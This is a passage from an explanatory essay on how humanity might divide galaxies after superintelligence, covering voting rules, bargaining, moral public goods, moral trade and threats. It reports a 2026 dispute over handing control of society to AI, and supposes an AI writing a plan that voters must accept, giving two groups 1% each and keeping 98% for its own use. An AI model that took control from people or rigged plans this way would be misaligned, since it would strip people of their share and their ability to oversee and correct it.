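| The one person who wants to prevent suffering | 1 | 10 |
| Each of the 49 who want to spread nature | 10 | 9.6 |
| Each of the other 50 | 5 | 5 |

The person who wants to prevent suffering rates the second future higher, which raises the product tenfold. The 49 nature lovers' lower ratings then reduce it to about 14% of that. The product still ends up about a third larger than for the first future, so wilderness without suffering wins. It would lose a majority vote by 49 to 1, and it would also lose if we added the ratings instead of multiplying them.

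The rule protects this minority only because granting its wish takes so little from the others. If the nature lovers rated the second future below about 9.5, ordinary wilderness would win. This method doesn't guarantee that whatever you care about will have some place in the long-term future, although John says it will. Setting aside 1% of the galaxies wouldn't satisfy the person who wants to prevent suffering either, because the animals in the other 99% would still suffer.

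The method also rewards lying. The nature lovers could rate the second future at 1 and get the ordinary wilderness they slightly prefer. An AI that could read people's true values from their behaviour or their brains might detect the lie, but many people would reasonably refuse to give any AI that power.

Even the choice of lowest rating can affect the result. If it were 0 instead of 1, any one person could reduce a future's product to zero. With 8 billion people rating, every future on offer would probably get a 0 from somebody, so they would all tie.

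John also hopes that deep democracy will hedge against moral error. Suppose the best possible use of a galaxy is worth 1,000 and any ordinary use is worth 1, but only 1% of people want the best use. If the majority decides everything, every galaxy is worth 1. If each group gets galaxies in proportion to its size, the average galaxy is worth about 11. A lottery that gave the 1% a 1% chance of controlling everything would be worth the same on average, but it would have a 99% chance of producing none of the best use.

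A common criticism is that deep democracy is too vague to disagree with. Few people object to a process that responds deeply to everyone's values, but they disagree once someone proposes a definite procedure. John mentions bargaining theory and quadratic voting as attempts to reach this ideal. In quadratic voting, people receive a fixed number of credits, and casting *n* votes on an issue costs *n*² credits. Suppose the galaxies must all be cities or all stay wild. If 60 people spend one credit each on cities and 40 people spend nine each on wilderness, wilderness wins by 120 votes to 60. Nash bargaining would give the wilderness side 40% of the galaxies.

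Another criticism is that trade already responds to what people care about and how much. Two people with different tastes can swap what they own until neither wants to swap again, without any AI that knows everyone's mind. If the poor have too little influence, a government can redistribute wealth. But nobody owns the galaxies yet, so people would still have to decide collectively who starts with what.

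Deep democracy also seems to assume that there will be one AI, or a few acting together, whose aims could determine the future. If companies instead keep selling millions of separate systems that follow their customers' instructions, no single system could apply the process to everyone. Governments would have to build it into law.

### Why the powerful might refuse

Both proposals need whoever controls very capable AI to give up that control, and powerful people have as little reason to do that as to accept equal shares. A kind leader who was unsure of their own moral views might include everyone anyway, but people would most need protection from a cruel or overconfident leader, who would have no such reason to include them.

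Nash bargaining makes the problem worse if the disagreement point reflects actual power. Suppose a government with the strongest AI could take 99% of the galaxies by force and would ruin the other 1% in the process. Bargaining would guarantee it the 99% and leave everyone to negotiate over the rest. Starting with everybody having nothing would be far more equal, but the government would have to accept this before it had any reason to.

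Sceptics point out that governments rarely let the public vote even on the most serious questions, and that no country holds a referendum on whether to launch its nuclear weapons. Defenders reply that a government may have to decide on a nuclear launch within minutes, while people could take years to settle the aims of a superintelligence. They add that many countries already give every adult one vote, so a vote of all humanity would be a fairly small step.

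Sceptics answer that governments shared power with ordinary people partly because they needed those people's work. A country that let its people learn, trade and speak freely usually became richer than one that didn't. People lose that leverage if AI does all the work.

### Leaving the decision to AI

The AI Futures Project would mostly leave questions like these to trustworthy AI. It accepts that building AI good enough at philosophy for the job may be very difficult and may not happen by default. In its scenario, people work with AI systems of roughly human ability for years before superintelligence arrives, which gives them time to make progress on the problem. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, the group says it is especially uncertain about how to organise government and society after extremely advanced AI.

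An AI involved in a collective decision might only advise voters, or it might write a plan for them to accept or reject. It might also follow a fixed rule that people had chosen, or do what it thought best, as in the earlier option of leaving all cosmic resources to an aligned AI.

Letting people accept or reject a plan gives them less power than it seems to. Suppose the three equal groups vote on the AI's plan, and nobody gets anything if it fails. The AI could offer A and B 1% of the galaxies each, offer C nothing and use the other 98% as it liked. A and B would both prefer 1% to nothing, so the plan would pass by two groups to one. If rejecting the plan led to equal shares instead, the AI would have to offer at least two of the groups more than a third each.

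*In Defense of ASI Socialism* (Charlie_Guthmann, 2026) proposes a fixed rule under which the state would take over all capital just before superintelligence arrives, then hand control to the superintelligence, which would be bound to give everyone good and roughly equal lives. Guthmann would prefer to stop AI development before that point, but thinks this plan would be better than letting people own galaxies because they happened to be rich at the right moment. He argues that efficiency would hardly matter, since even 1% of what a market economy could produce with superintelligence would be enough for everyone to live well.

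Guthmann compares humans under this arrangement to gorillas in a zoo, who receive a fixed amount of food and otherwise live as they like. A reader replies that this is enlightened despotism under a ruler nobody can challenge. The reader also doubts that a superintelligence could find a fair division just by knowing more. Two people can know all the same facts and still disagree about whether someone who wants more should get more.

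In the broadest version, now called handover, humanity hands control of its future to AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most people would have consented to it. She quotes Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction for itself and humanity, if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo finds it unclear how they could ever do that. She considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of what a handover might look like.

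### The dispute of November 2026

By the time Teslo's essay appeared on 11 November 2026, people who run AI companies were publicly arguing about handover. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had given a lecture at Harvard about what he calls the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will replace humans as the main force behind society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. He urged his audience to reject the consensus. Ball published a version of the lecture on OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

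Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They reason that once AI is plainly better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical. The report also cites Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He has also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decide less well.

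In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible future economy in which superintelligent AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. He added that their judgement could derive from human values. Distributing galaxies this way would resemble both the rule of reward for contribution and Yudkowsky's plan, with an AI deciding what counts as a contribution.

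Other executives supported human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk repeated his long-held view that humans will be like pet Labradors once superintelligence arrives, though he supports technology that would connect brains to computers so that people can keep up.

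Amodei responded the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused Axios, which had published the report, of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

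Amodei also accused rival executives of adopting slogans about human control without changing what they build. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks in his post.

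Some critics don't believe the denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams also cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and says the idea is extremely unpopular with the public.

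Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is harder to apply to the galaxies than to a car. Before an AI can work out what 8 billion people would want, or which plan has the highest product of gains, someone must choose the disagreement point, decide whose wishes count and say what happens if people reject the answer. The calculation looks like a task, but those choices would govern everyone. Voters could make those choices, revise them through regular elections, and leave the calculation to an AI. *Liberalism Forever* (Salib 2026) defends regular elections, along with markets, as the best way to govern the far future.

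## Pooling shares to pay for what many people value

People could divide the galaxies into individual shares and still vote on how to use part of every share. One reason to vote is that owners who decide alone may spend almost nothing on something they all want. This can happen with a moral public good, which is something many people want for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as poverty relief in distant countries.

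The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses an imaginary kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants to explain the problem. Each peasant earns one coin and each noble earns 10,000. Each noble cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants put together. Everyone's welfare grows with the logarithm of their income, so an extra coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble.

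A noble still won't give a coin away, because they care a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, which makes giving the coin a hundredth as attractive as keeping it. But if a law takes one coin from every noble, each noble loses one coin and the peasants gain a thousand. Every noble considers that ten times as good as keeping their own coin, so they would all vote for the tax.

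IssaRice, in *Moral public goods example*, sets up the calculation of how much tax a noble would accept. The best tax for a noble maximizes the product of their own income and a peasant's income. With no tax, the product is 10,000. A 45% tax leaves the noble with 5,500 coins and each peasant with 5.5, for a product of 30,250. A 90% tax brings the product back to 10,000, so 90% is the most a noble would accept.

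Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) applies this reasoning to galaxies. Forethought traces the idea, though not the name, to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that everyone might be willing to help relieve poverty "provided everyone else did". The idea could matter more in space than on Earth, because people will never visit most of the galaxies they own. They will mostly get the satisfaction of knowing that something they believe in exists there.

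### Forethought's model

Suppose a million people own one galaxy each. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, so anyone deciding alone chooses copies. If everyone chose the shared good instead, there would be a million galaxies of it, which each person would value as much as a thousand galaxies of their own copies.

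Forethought then adds ordinary comforts. In the fuller model, people care about three kinds of spending:

- Basics, such as food and shelter, level off. Spending *x* dollars on them gives √*x* points.
- Private projects, such as copies of oneself, give 0.025 points per dollar without levelling off.
- The shared good gives everyone 5 trillionths of a point per dollar, whoever spends it, also without levelling off.

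There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion.

| | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | All the rest | $0 |
| Equal owners who decide alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal owners who act together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

After a person has spent $*x* on basics, another dollar adds 1/(2√*x*) points. At $400 this falls to 0.025, the same as a dollar spent on private projects, so someone deciding alone stops there and spends the other $9,600 on private projects. If everyone acts together and gives a dollar each, the shared good gets $10 billion. That is worth 0.05 points to each person, twice as much as a dollar of private projects and more than any dollar of basics after the first hundred. Each person therefore gives $9,900, and their score rises from 260 to 505.

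Pooling funds a shared good only if enough people take part. In this model, people value a dollar spent on private projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good, so a world of 4 billion people would give the shared good nothing even if they acted together. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible.

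Forethought tentatively concludes that power should be spread widely, but that some government should be able to tax people for shared goods they vote for. If individuals have total control of their own resources, or if millions of small states can't compel one another to contribute, the result is the outcome in the second row of the table.

### Ten billion people with one share each

In a simplified example, each of 10 billion people has one share, which is about two galaxies or 100 billion stars. A person who keeps *c* shares for themselves gets ln *c* points, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the more they keep, the less each additional amount adds. They also get a millionth of a point for every share that anyone spends on a moral good.

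1. Someone deciding alone starts with *c* = 1. At that level, giving costs them one point per share given and returns a millionth of a point, so they give nothing. They would start to give only if they owned more than a million shares.
2. Now suppose a rule makes everyone give the same amount. If each person keeps *c*, the moral good receives 10^10 × (1 − *c*) shares. Each person's score is ln *c* + 10^−6 × 10^10 × (1 − *c*), or ln *c* + 10,000 × (1 − *c*).
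3. Keeping slightly more now gains 1/*c* points per share kept and loses 10,000. These are equal when *c* = 1/10,000. So everyone would choose a rule under which they keep 0.01% of their share and give 99.99%.
4. Without the rule, each person's score is ln 1, which is 0. With it, they lose 9.2 points of private satisfaction and gain 9,999 from the moral good, for a total of about 9,990.

More generally, if *N* people each get *a* points per share spent on the good, each prefers to keep 1/(*aN*) of their share, as long as *aN* is more than 1. In this example, the 0.01% that each person keeps would still be 10 million stars.

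Everyone is better off with the rule, but each person would do even better if they alone were exempt. Someone who kept their whole share while the others gave would gain 9.2 points and lose only a millionth of a point from the moral good. Since this is true for all 10 billion people, asking for voluntary gifts would raise nothing.

### Which preferences the argument needs

If private preferences are linear, people give either everything or nothing. Suppose a person gets *c* points for keeping *c* shares, instead of ln *c*. Under a common rule, each share they give takes away one point and adds 10,000, so they would want everyone to give everything. If they cared 100,000 times less about the moral good, each share given would add only 0.1 points, and they would want everyone to give nothing.

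Forethought expects linear preferences to determine most spending in a very rich world, because people quickly satisfy the wants that level off. People without linear preferences may also sell most of their resources to people with such preferences. But these preferences could be selfish. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) mentions people who want to live as long as possible, or to collect cosmic resources the way others collect stamps. A binding rule might make such people generous even though wealth alone wouldn't.

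The case for spreading power widely is weaker than the case for binding contributions. In the example with logarithms, a dictator who owned all 10 billion shares would keep a million and spend the other 99.99% on the moral good. The million shares would nearly satisfy the dictator's private wants, so even a slight moral concern would be enough to direct the rest to the moral good. Ten billion equal owners would spend the same amount on it under the rule they all prefer.

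A dictator can even give more to the moral good than many separate owners would. Suppose each person wants one share for themselves and has no use for a second, but cares so little about the moral good that they wouldn't give up any of their share even in exchange for everyone else doing the same. Ten billion equal owners would then give nothing, while a dictator would keep one share and give away the rest. Forethought acknowledges cases like this. Its argument for wide distribution works best when private preferences are linear, because a dictator with such preferences might never give anything to the moral good. A simpler reason to worry about dictators is that they alone would choose what counts as good.

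Forethought also points out that people today often behave as if they set aside a fixed fraction of their money for good causes, however much good the money does. Donors who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought rarely give a much larger part of their income. If people decide about galaxies the same way, a rule that makes each gift 10 billion times as effective won't make them want to give more.

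Foreign aid gives some evidence about what people do when they could act together. In 1970 the UN General Assembly set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of national income, and most have never reached it. A sceptic can conclude that voters don't care much about poverty abroad. Christiano's supporters can answer that no country can make the others pay. But large countries could do a great deal on their own, and most choose not to. People may be more generous with galaxies they will never see than with their wages, but nobody has tested this.

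### When people want different goods

The worked example assumes that everyone wants the same moral good. Suppose instead that 6 billion people want galaxies full of cities, 4 billion want them left wild, and neither side cares about the other's goal.

| | Score of each city supporter | Score of each wilderness supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pools | 0 | 0 |
| Each side pools its own shares | about 5,990 | about 3,990 |
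| The majority taxes everyone to pay for cities | about 9,990 | −9.2 |

Both sides gain a lot if each pools its own shares. But the city supporters gain even more by taxing everyone, which leaves the wilderness supporters worse off than if nobody had pooled anything. The gains shrink as people split into more groups. With 10,000 groups of a million people each, pooling would no longer be worthwhile for anyone.

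People may also prefer to pool with a smaller group even when they could join a larger one to fund something more people want. In an example from Forethought, a nationalist whose nation has a tenth of the world's people values a benefit to that nation a hundred times as much as a benefit that everyone in the world wants. Pooling with the whole world would bring in only ten times as many people, so the nationalist pools with their compatriots.

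Pooling can harm people who think its result is bad, even if they contribute no shares to it. Suppose each wilderness supporter loses a millionth of a point for every share used for cities. When each side pools its own shares, a wilderness supporter gains about 3,990 points from the wild galaxies but loses 6,000 from the cities, so they would prefer that nobody had pooled. Under the majority's tax, their score would be about −10,000.

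The majority couldn't make up for this by giving them more to spend on themselves. Even a person who owned all 10 billion shares would get only about 23 points from owning them, since ln 10^10 is about 23. That would compensate for cities on 23 million shares, or 0.23% of the total. When one side considers morally evil what the other considers morally good, they may not find any large project that leaves everyone better off.

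Forethought accepts that people might pool their resources for things its authors would dislike, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers, or consider worthless, such as vast nature reserves. It doesn't expect such cases to outweigh the benefits of pooling, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. This is plausible for people today, but it's a guess about future people, who will have had much longer to develop their own ideas of what is good.

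### A tax chosen by vote

Forethought currently considers taxation the best way to pay for moral public goods. People can't refuse to pay just because they hope others will, and the tax doesn't need unanimous agreement.

Taxpayers don't need to care equally about the moral good. In the worked example, someone who cared a hundred times less about it would prefer a tax rate of 99% to one of 99.99%. They would score about 91 points at 99.99%, compared with 94 at 99% and 0 with no tax. This supports Forethought's suggestion that how altruistic people are may matter less than which goods they agree on. But someone who cared 100,000 times less than the others would gain only 0.1 points from the good and lose 9.2 from the tax.

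The tax could also be fairer to minorities. A law could fix how much each person gives and let them choose which good to support, as long as at least a few million others supported it too. In the example, the city's supporters and the wilderness's supporters could then each pool their shares, and neither group could tax the other. It would be hard to stop people from using their contributions for private ends. A billionaire's followers might declare his palace a moral good. A panel with the power to reject the palace could also reject a minority's sincere beliefs.

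Distant galaxies would be hard to tax, so it would be easier to set aside the pooled part before handing out shares. Each person would receive 10 million stars, and the rest would go into the common fund. People would then be deciding collectively how to use nearly all resources, with the problems of voting described earlier.

### Contracts that need enough signatures

People who object to compulsory taxes might prefer an assurance contract, which binds the signers only if enough people sign. If the contract required everyone's signature, nobody could benefit without contributing, but a single refusal would block it. If each of 10 billion people had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing by mistake, about 10,000 would do so.

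A lower threshold allows for mistakes but tempts people to let others pay. Forethought models a contract among 1,000 people that takes effect if 90% of them sign. Each signer then pays $1, and each person values a dollar spent on the shared good as much as one cent spent on themselves. If 900 sign, everyone gets $9 worth of benefit, including those who didn't pay. People are equally happy to sign or not when each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, in which case the contract takes effect about 33% of the time.

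If 100 million people each value a dollar spent on the good at a tenth of a cent, the contract takes effect 99% of the time. If they value it at a thousandth of a cent, the contract almost always fails, even though it would give each signer $900 of benefit for $1. Forethought puts the chance of success in that case at 0.001%, but solving its equation gives about 0.1%, which is still very low.

In the worked example, people are asked to sign away 99.99% of their share, and the contract takes effect if 9 billion of the 10 billion sign. Success is worth about 9,000 points to each person, and each signer gives up 9.2. Even if the count is as close as it could be, the chance that one more signature decides the outcome is about 1 in 75,000, so signing gains a person only 0.12 points on average. People don't sign, because the contract would take effect about half the time and they would then lose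 9.2 points.

This assumes that people sign independently, get only one chance and care only about the result. In practice, many people contribute because they think it's fair or because their neighbours are watching. Forethought doubts that such pressure works in groups of more than hundreds or thousands. It's less sure about contracts with several rounds, in which people could see who had already contributed, and has spent less time studying them.

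Some refinements to the contract don't help much. One version pays signers a small sum if the contract fails, but people hold back because they hope it will succeed without them, and the payment doesn't change that.

Advanced technology could also create new ways to avoid paying. If people could alter their own minds, someone who expected such a contract might make themselves stop caring about the good before the organisers asked them to sign. The organisers could promise in advance to count everyone who had ever cared, but then people would have a reason to alter their minds before the organisers made that promise.

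Forethought also describes evidential cooperation in large worlds, a way to fund shared goods without governments or contracts. It assumes that your choice is evidence of what others who reason like you will choose. If reality contains enormous numbers of distant civilisations, your decision to fund a good they also value suggests that many of them will do the same. Keeping everything suggests that they will too, so you can't expect them to pay while you don't. Even a dictator would then have a reason to fund shared goods. But this works only for people who accept a disputed theory of rational choice and believe that many distant strangers reason as they do.

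### Trade between groups with different aims

In a deal between two groups, each side knows the deal will fail unless it contributes, so neither can leave the other to contribute alone. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) studies deals that are possible because people have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better.

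Such deals can work even between direct opponents. Ord imagines two colleagues, one about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and the other about to give $1,000 to a campaign against it. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the full $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like.

The city and wilderness supporters could do the same. Suppose the city side owns 60 galaxies and the wilderness side owns 40. Each side gets one point for every galaxy used its own way, loses a point for every galaxy used the other side's way, and gets 0.3 points for every galaxy put to a third use that both sides like. Without a deal, the city side scores 20 and the wilderness side scores −20. If each gives 40 galaxies to the third use, the city side scores 44 and the wilderness side scores 4. Both gain 24 points, although they still disagree completely about cities.

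In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a much larger bargain. Most people might want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies. MacAskill told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that each side in a deal like this might get 99.99% of what it would have if it controlled everything.

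Groups could also trade because they prefer different kinds of star systems, want resources at different times or have different attitudes to risk. Someone who dislikes risk might give up a distant galaxy that aliens may already occupy in exchange for something smaller but certain. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that groups competing for power may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting over everything.

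If both sides have linear preferences and don't care where their galaxies are, they have less to gain. Suppose each owns one galaxy, and they find a way to use both that each considers 90% as good as its own ideal. Each then gets 1.8 galaxies' worth of value instead of 1. With two sides, a compromise can at most double the value each gets, and it isn't worth making if each considers it less than half as good as its ideal. A society that is both very blissful and very wise might satisfy people who care only about bliss as well as people who care mainly about wisdom. But MacAskill doubts that groups with different ideas of the best possible experience would often find a compromise that good.

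MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people whose views seem similar may have less to trade than people with very different views. For example, two people who each want to fill the same galaxies with worship of a different god can't easily combine their plans, and either might find it easier to make a deal with an environmentalist.

Pooling has no such limit when people share a goal. In Forethought's example with a million galaxies, each person gained a thousandfold by giving up projects that no one else valued. To gain a hundredfold through compromise, at least a hundred groups would need to find a single use of resources that all considered nearly ideal.

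Superintelligence could make such deals easier to negotiate and enforce, but a harder problem, which Ord calls counterfactual trust, would remain. Victoria can check whether Paul eats meat, but she can't easily know whether he would have stopped without the deal. Similarly, a group might accept payment for leaving a galaxy wild when it never meant to build there, or threaten to do something cruel so that others will pay it not to. A majority could also prevent good trades by banning whatever a minority values most.

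### How good a divided universe could be

*Beyond Existential Risk* disputes Nick Bostrom's suggestion that likely futures tend to be either very good or very bad. If different groups own different parts of the universe, some may use their galaxies in the best possible way while others do almost nothing of value with theirs. The total value could then be anywhere from almost none to nearly the most possible. The same can happen within one person's share if they use part of it for themselves and part for what is best.

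In the earlier example, the best use of a galaxy is worth 1,000, an ordinary use is worth 1, and only 1% of people want the best use. Dividing the galaxies made the average one worth about 11. If everyone instead contributed to the best use, the average would be almost 1,000, but if they all contributed to an ordinary use that most people like, it would be about 1. So pooling could be much better or much worse than having each person use their share separately. Forethought hopes that if some uses really are better than others, many people will care about that at least slightly, which would make it natural to pool for the best use. But a use can also be popular because it's familiar. For example, humans might fund happy societies of beings like themselves when other minds could get far more joy from the same resources.

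Trade could improve the result without requiring everyone to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the population as a whole. If everyone without linear preferences sold their distant galaxies, the 1% who want the best use might end up with 10% of them. The average galaxy would then be worth about 100, a tenth of what is possible.

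Early owners of territory in space might keep it indefinitely, whatever they did with it. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a star system may be much easier to defend than to attack, because the distances between stars are huge and defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy what an attacker wants. If some owners filled their territory with suffering, a divided universe could be worse than an empty one, even if most of its galaxies were good.

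## When a minority uses its share for what others abhor

Even a very small minority might do great harm with its share. Suppose 0.1% of people want to create as much suffering as they can. With equal individual shares, they would receive 20 million of the 20 billion galaxies, but with a majority vote they would receive none, because the other 99.9% would reject their plan.

Hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, but many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer. In an online survey with about 1,000 usable responses, 10–14% of Americans and 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently agreed with statements such as that they would, if they could, create a system that makes deserving people suffer unbearably forever. Online surveys are unreliable on questions this abstract, and agreeing with such a statement is very different from acting on it. But if 10% of people used 1% of their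 share for endless punishment, 0.1% of the galaxies would be used for it.

### The break-even sum

Suppose an ordinary galaxy is worth 1 and a galaxy full of suffering is worth −*k*. It then takes *k* ordinary galaxies to make up for one terrible one.

- Ordinary galaxies: 20 billion − 20 million = 19.98 billion, worth 1 each
- Terrible galaxies: 20 million, worth −*k* each
- Total = 19.98 billion − 20 million × *k*
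- The total is zero when *k* = 19.98 billion ÷ 20 million = 999

If *k* is more than 999, the universe as a whole is worse than an empty one. More generally, if a fraction *f* of the galaxies are terrible, the break-even value of *k* is (1 − *f*)/*f*.

| Who wants to create suffering | Galaxies they would hold | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of people | 200 million | 99 |
| 0.1% of people | 20 million | 999 |
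| One person in a million | 20,000 | 999,999 |
| One person out of 8 billion | 2.5 | about 8 billion |

The loss can be serious well before the break-even point. If the minority is 0.1% of people and *k* is 100, the total falls by about a tenth.

A *k* above 999 is easy to imagine if some owners use their galaxies far more intensively than others. A comfortable civilisation might settle a thousand people around each star, while someone determined to produce suffering might run a billion tormented digital minds around each. If each of those minds suffers as much as each settler enjoys life, *k* is a million. Good uses can be intensive too. Adding the 1% of people from the earlier example, who put their galaxies to a use worth 1,000 each, would raise the break-even value of *k* to about 11,000.

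A vote prevents the harm only if most people oppose it. If 60% of people wanted galaxies full of farm animals living in pain, shares would limit the animals to 60% of the galaxies, while a majority vote could put them everywhere. Letting one randomly drawn ballot decide would give the cruel 0.1% a one-in-a-thousand chance of controlling everything. On average, that is as bad as giving them 20 million galaxies, so the break-even point is still 999.

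### Which moral views accept the sum

The sum assumes that good and bad galaxies can be compared, and that each additional galaxy of either kind matters as much as the last. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximize total happiness minus suffering, accept both assumptions. They can still disagree about *k*, because they can disagree about how much happiness makes up for an hour of torture.

Someone who gives suffering extra weight will choose a higher *k*. If they think no amount of happiness can make up for torture, *k* is infinite and a single terrible galaxy makes the total negative. They would then have to prefer an empty universe to one that was wonderful almost everywhere.

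Other views hold that value has a limit. Suppose the good in the universe can be worth at most 100 points and the bad can be no worse than −100. If we count the good and the bad separately, 19.98 billion good galaxies would probably reach the upper limit and 20 million terrible ones the lower limit, for a total of zero. If the bad has no limit, the total could be far below zero. Forethought concludes that on such views even a mostly excellent universe probably won't be good overall. If we instead add everything together before applying the limit, the universe can still come close to the maximum, provided *k* isn't too high.

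Many people would refuse to do the sum. If it is wrong to torture one being for the benefit of others, the victims have a complaint even when *k* is 1 and the total is enormous, so the number 999 doesn't matter. Believers in deserved punishment might do the sum but count some of the suffering as good. Someone who cares only about their own life and family may not mind what happens in a galaxy they will never hear from.

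### Filling most of the universe by purchase

A minority that wants nothing cruel can also come to direct most of the galaxies. Forethought compares such a minority to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny part of the world's wealth, but he can get most of the coins because nearly every collector would rather have his money.

Suppose 1% of the world's 8 billion people have linear preferences and want as many galaxies as possible for some purpose of their own. The other 99% are content with a little, and nine out of ten of them each sell their whole share of 2.5 galaxies.

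- Sellers: 0.9 × 7.92 billion = 7.13 billion people
- Galaxies sold: 7.13 billion × 2.5 = 17.8 billion
- Galaxies the 1% now hold, with their own: about 18 billion, or 90% of the total

Maria received $500 a galaxy for selling at once. At that price, the purchase would cost $8.9 trillion, less than 2% of the world's personal wealth. If the 1% consisted of ten equal groups with different aims, each would use about 9% of the universe according to its own values, so none would dominate.

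Every seller agreed to the sale and preferred what they got, which largely answers any complaint from the sellers themselves, as long as they understood the sale and didn't need the money to live. But their preferences might change. Forethought points out about bargaining that people who are easy to satisfy today may want more without limit once they are very rich, so a deal they would welcome now could look terrible to them later.

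The other people affected by the sale didn't agree to it. Someone who kept their own 2.5 galaxies may still care whether the rest of the universe holds happy families or endless copies of one billionaire. They have no more claim to decide this than the buyers do, but the sale doesn't address their objection. More importantly, the beings who will live in the purchased galaxies took no part in the sale. They may have little to complain about if their lives are good, but if their lives are miserable, it doesn't help them that their creator paid a fair price.

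Sales can therefore make the first problem worse. If the 0.1% who want suffering bought nine galaxies for each one they started with, they would hold 1% of the total and the break-even *k* would fall from 999 to 99. At $500 each, the 180 million extra galaxies would cost $90 billion, which a few of the world's richest people could pay on their own. Making shares inalienable would prevent this but would also stop harmless buyers.

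At the same price, everyone else could also buy the cruel minority's original 20 million galaxies for $10 billion, or $1.25 for each person alive. The minority might refuse, since money is little use to people who want to cause suffering and can no longer buy the means to do it. Paying people to give up cruel plans also gives others a reason to invent such plans in order to be paid.

### Threats

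Suppose Alice owns one galaxy and doesn't care about animals. Bob owns ten and cares about animals a lot. Alice threatens to fill her galaxy with suffering animals unless Bob gives her four of his. She gets one point for each galaxy she can use as she likes, and nothing from a galaxy full of animals. Bob gets one point for each galaxy he keeps and loses five if the animals suffer.

| | Alice's score | Bob's score |
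|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 1 | 10 |
| Alice makes the threat and Bob pays | 5 | 6 |
| Bob refuses and Alice carries it out | 0 | 5 |

Bob does better by giving Alice something to hold back than by letting her go ahead. But as Forethought observes, either way he would consider the world worse than if Alice had never existed. This distinguishes a threat from an ordinary trade, which both sides prefer to no contact.

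If Bob refuses, Alice has no reason to carry out the threat, because she would get more from using her galaxy normally. So the threat works only if she can bind herself in advance to carry it out. The same technology that would let distant groups make reliable contracts might let her do so. Bob could also bind himself never to give in to threats. If Alice learns of this before she binds herself, she has nothing to gain by threatening him. If both bind themselves before hearing from the other, the animals suffer, although neither Alice nor Bob wanted that.

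One proposed defence is for Bob to give himself an additional aversion to something harmless. For example, he could make himself mind the existence of platinum spheres as much as he minds animal suffering, so that Alice would threaten to make spheres instead. If she carried out the threat, the universe would contain some useless spheres but no extra suffering. Alice would go back to threatening animals unless she believed that Bob minded the spheres as much and he gave in as readily as before.

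People willing to make threats could take most of the resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Forethought suggests that people with the best moral views may be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose nearly everything. Threats that were carried out would be worse. Someone making a threat chooses whatever the victim would hate most, which suggests a high *k*, and by the earlier calculation a thousandth of all galaxies might then be enough to cancel the value of the rest. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that unless people find a way to prevent threats, the future could "even end up worse than nothing".

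There is little public research on how likely any of this is. Forethought says it hasn't looked into threats closely, and that researchers hesitate to publish because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. It also doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, presumably because some groups would expect to gain from making them.

A court would also struggle to recognise a threat, because a farmer who always meant to raise animals in her galaxy, but would accept payment to stop, may look exactly like Alice. It would be simpler to forbid the cruelty itself, whatever the owner's motive. Everyone would then know that an owner could not carry out such a threat, so nobody could profit from making one.

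### Banning the worst uses

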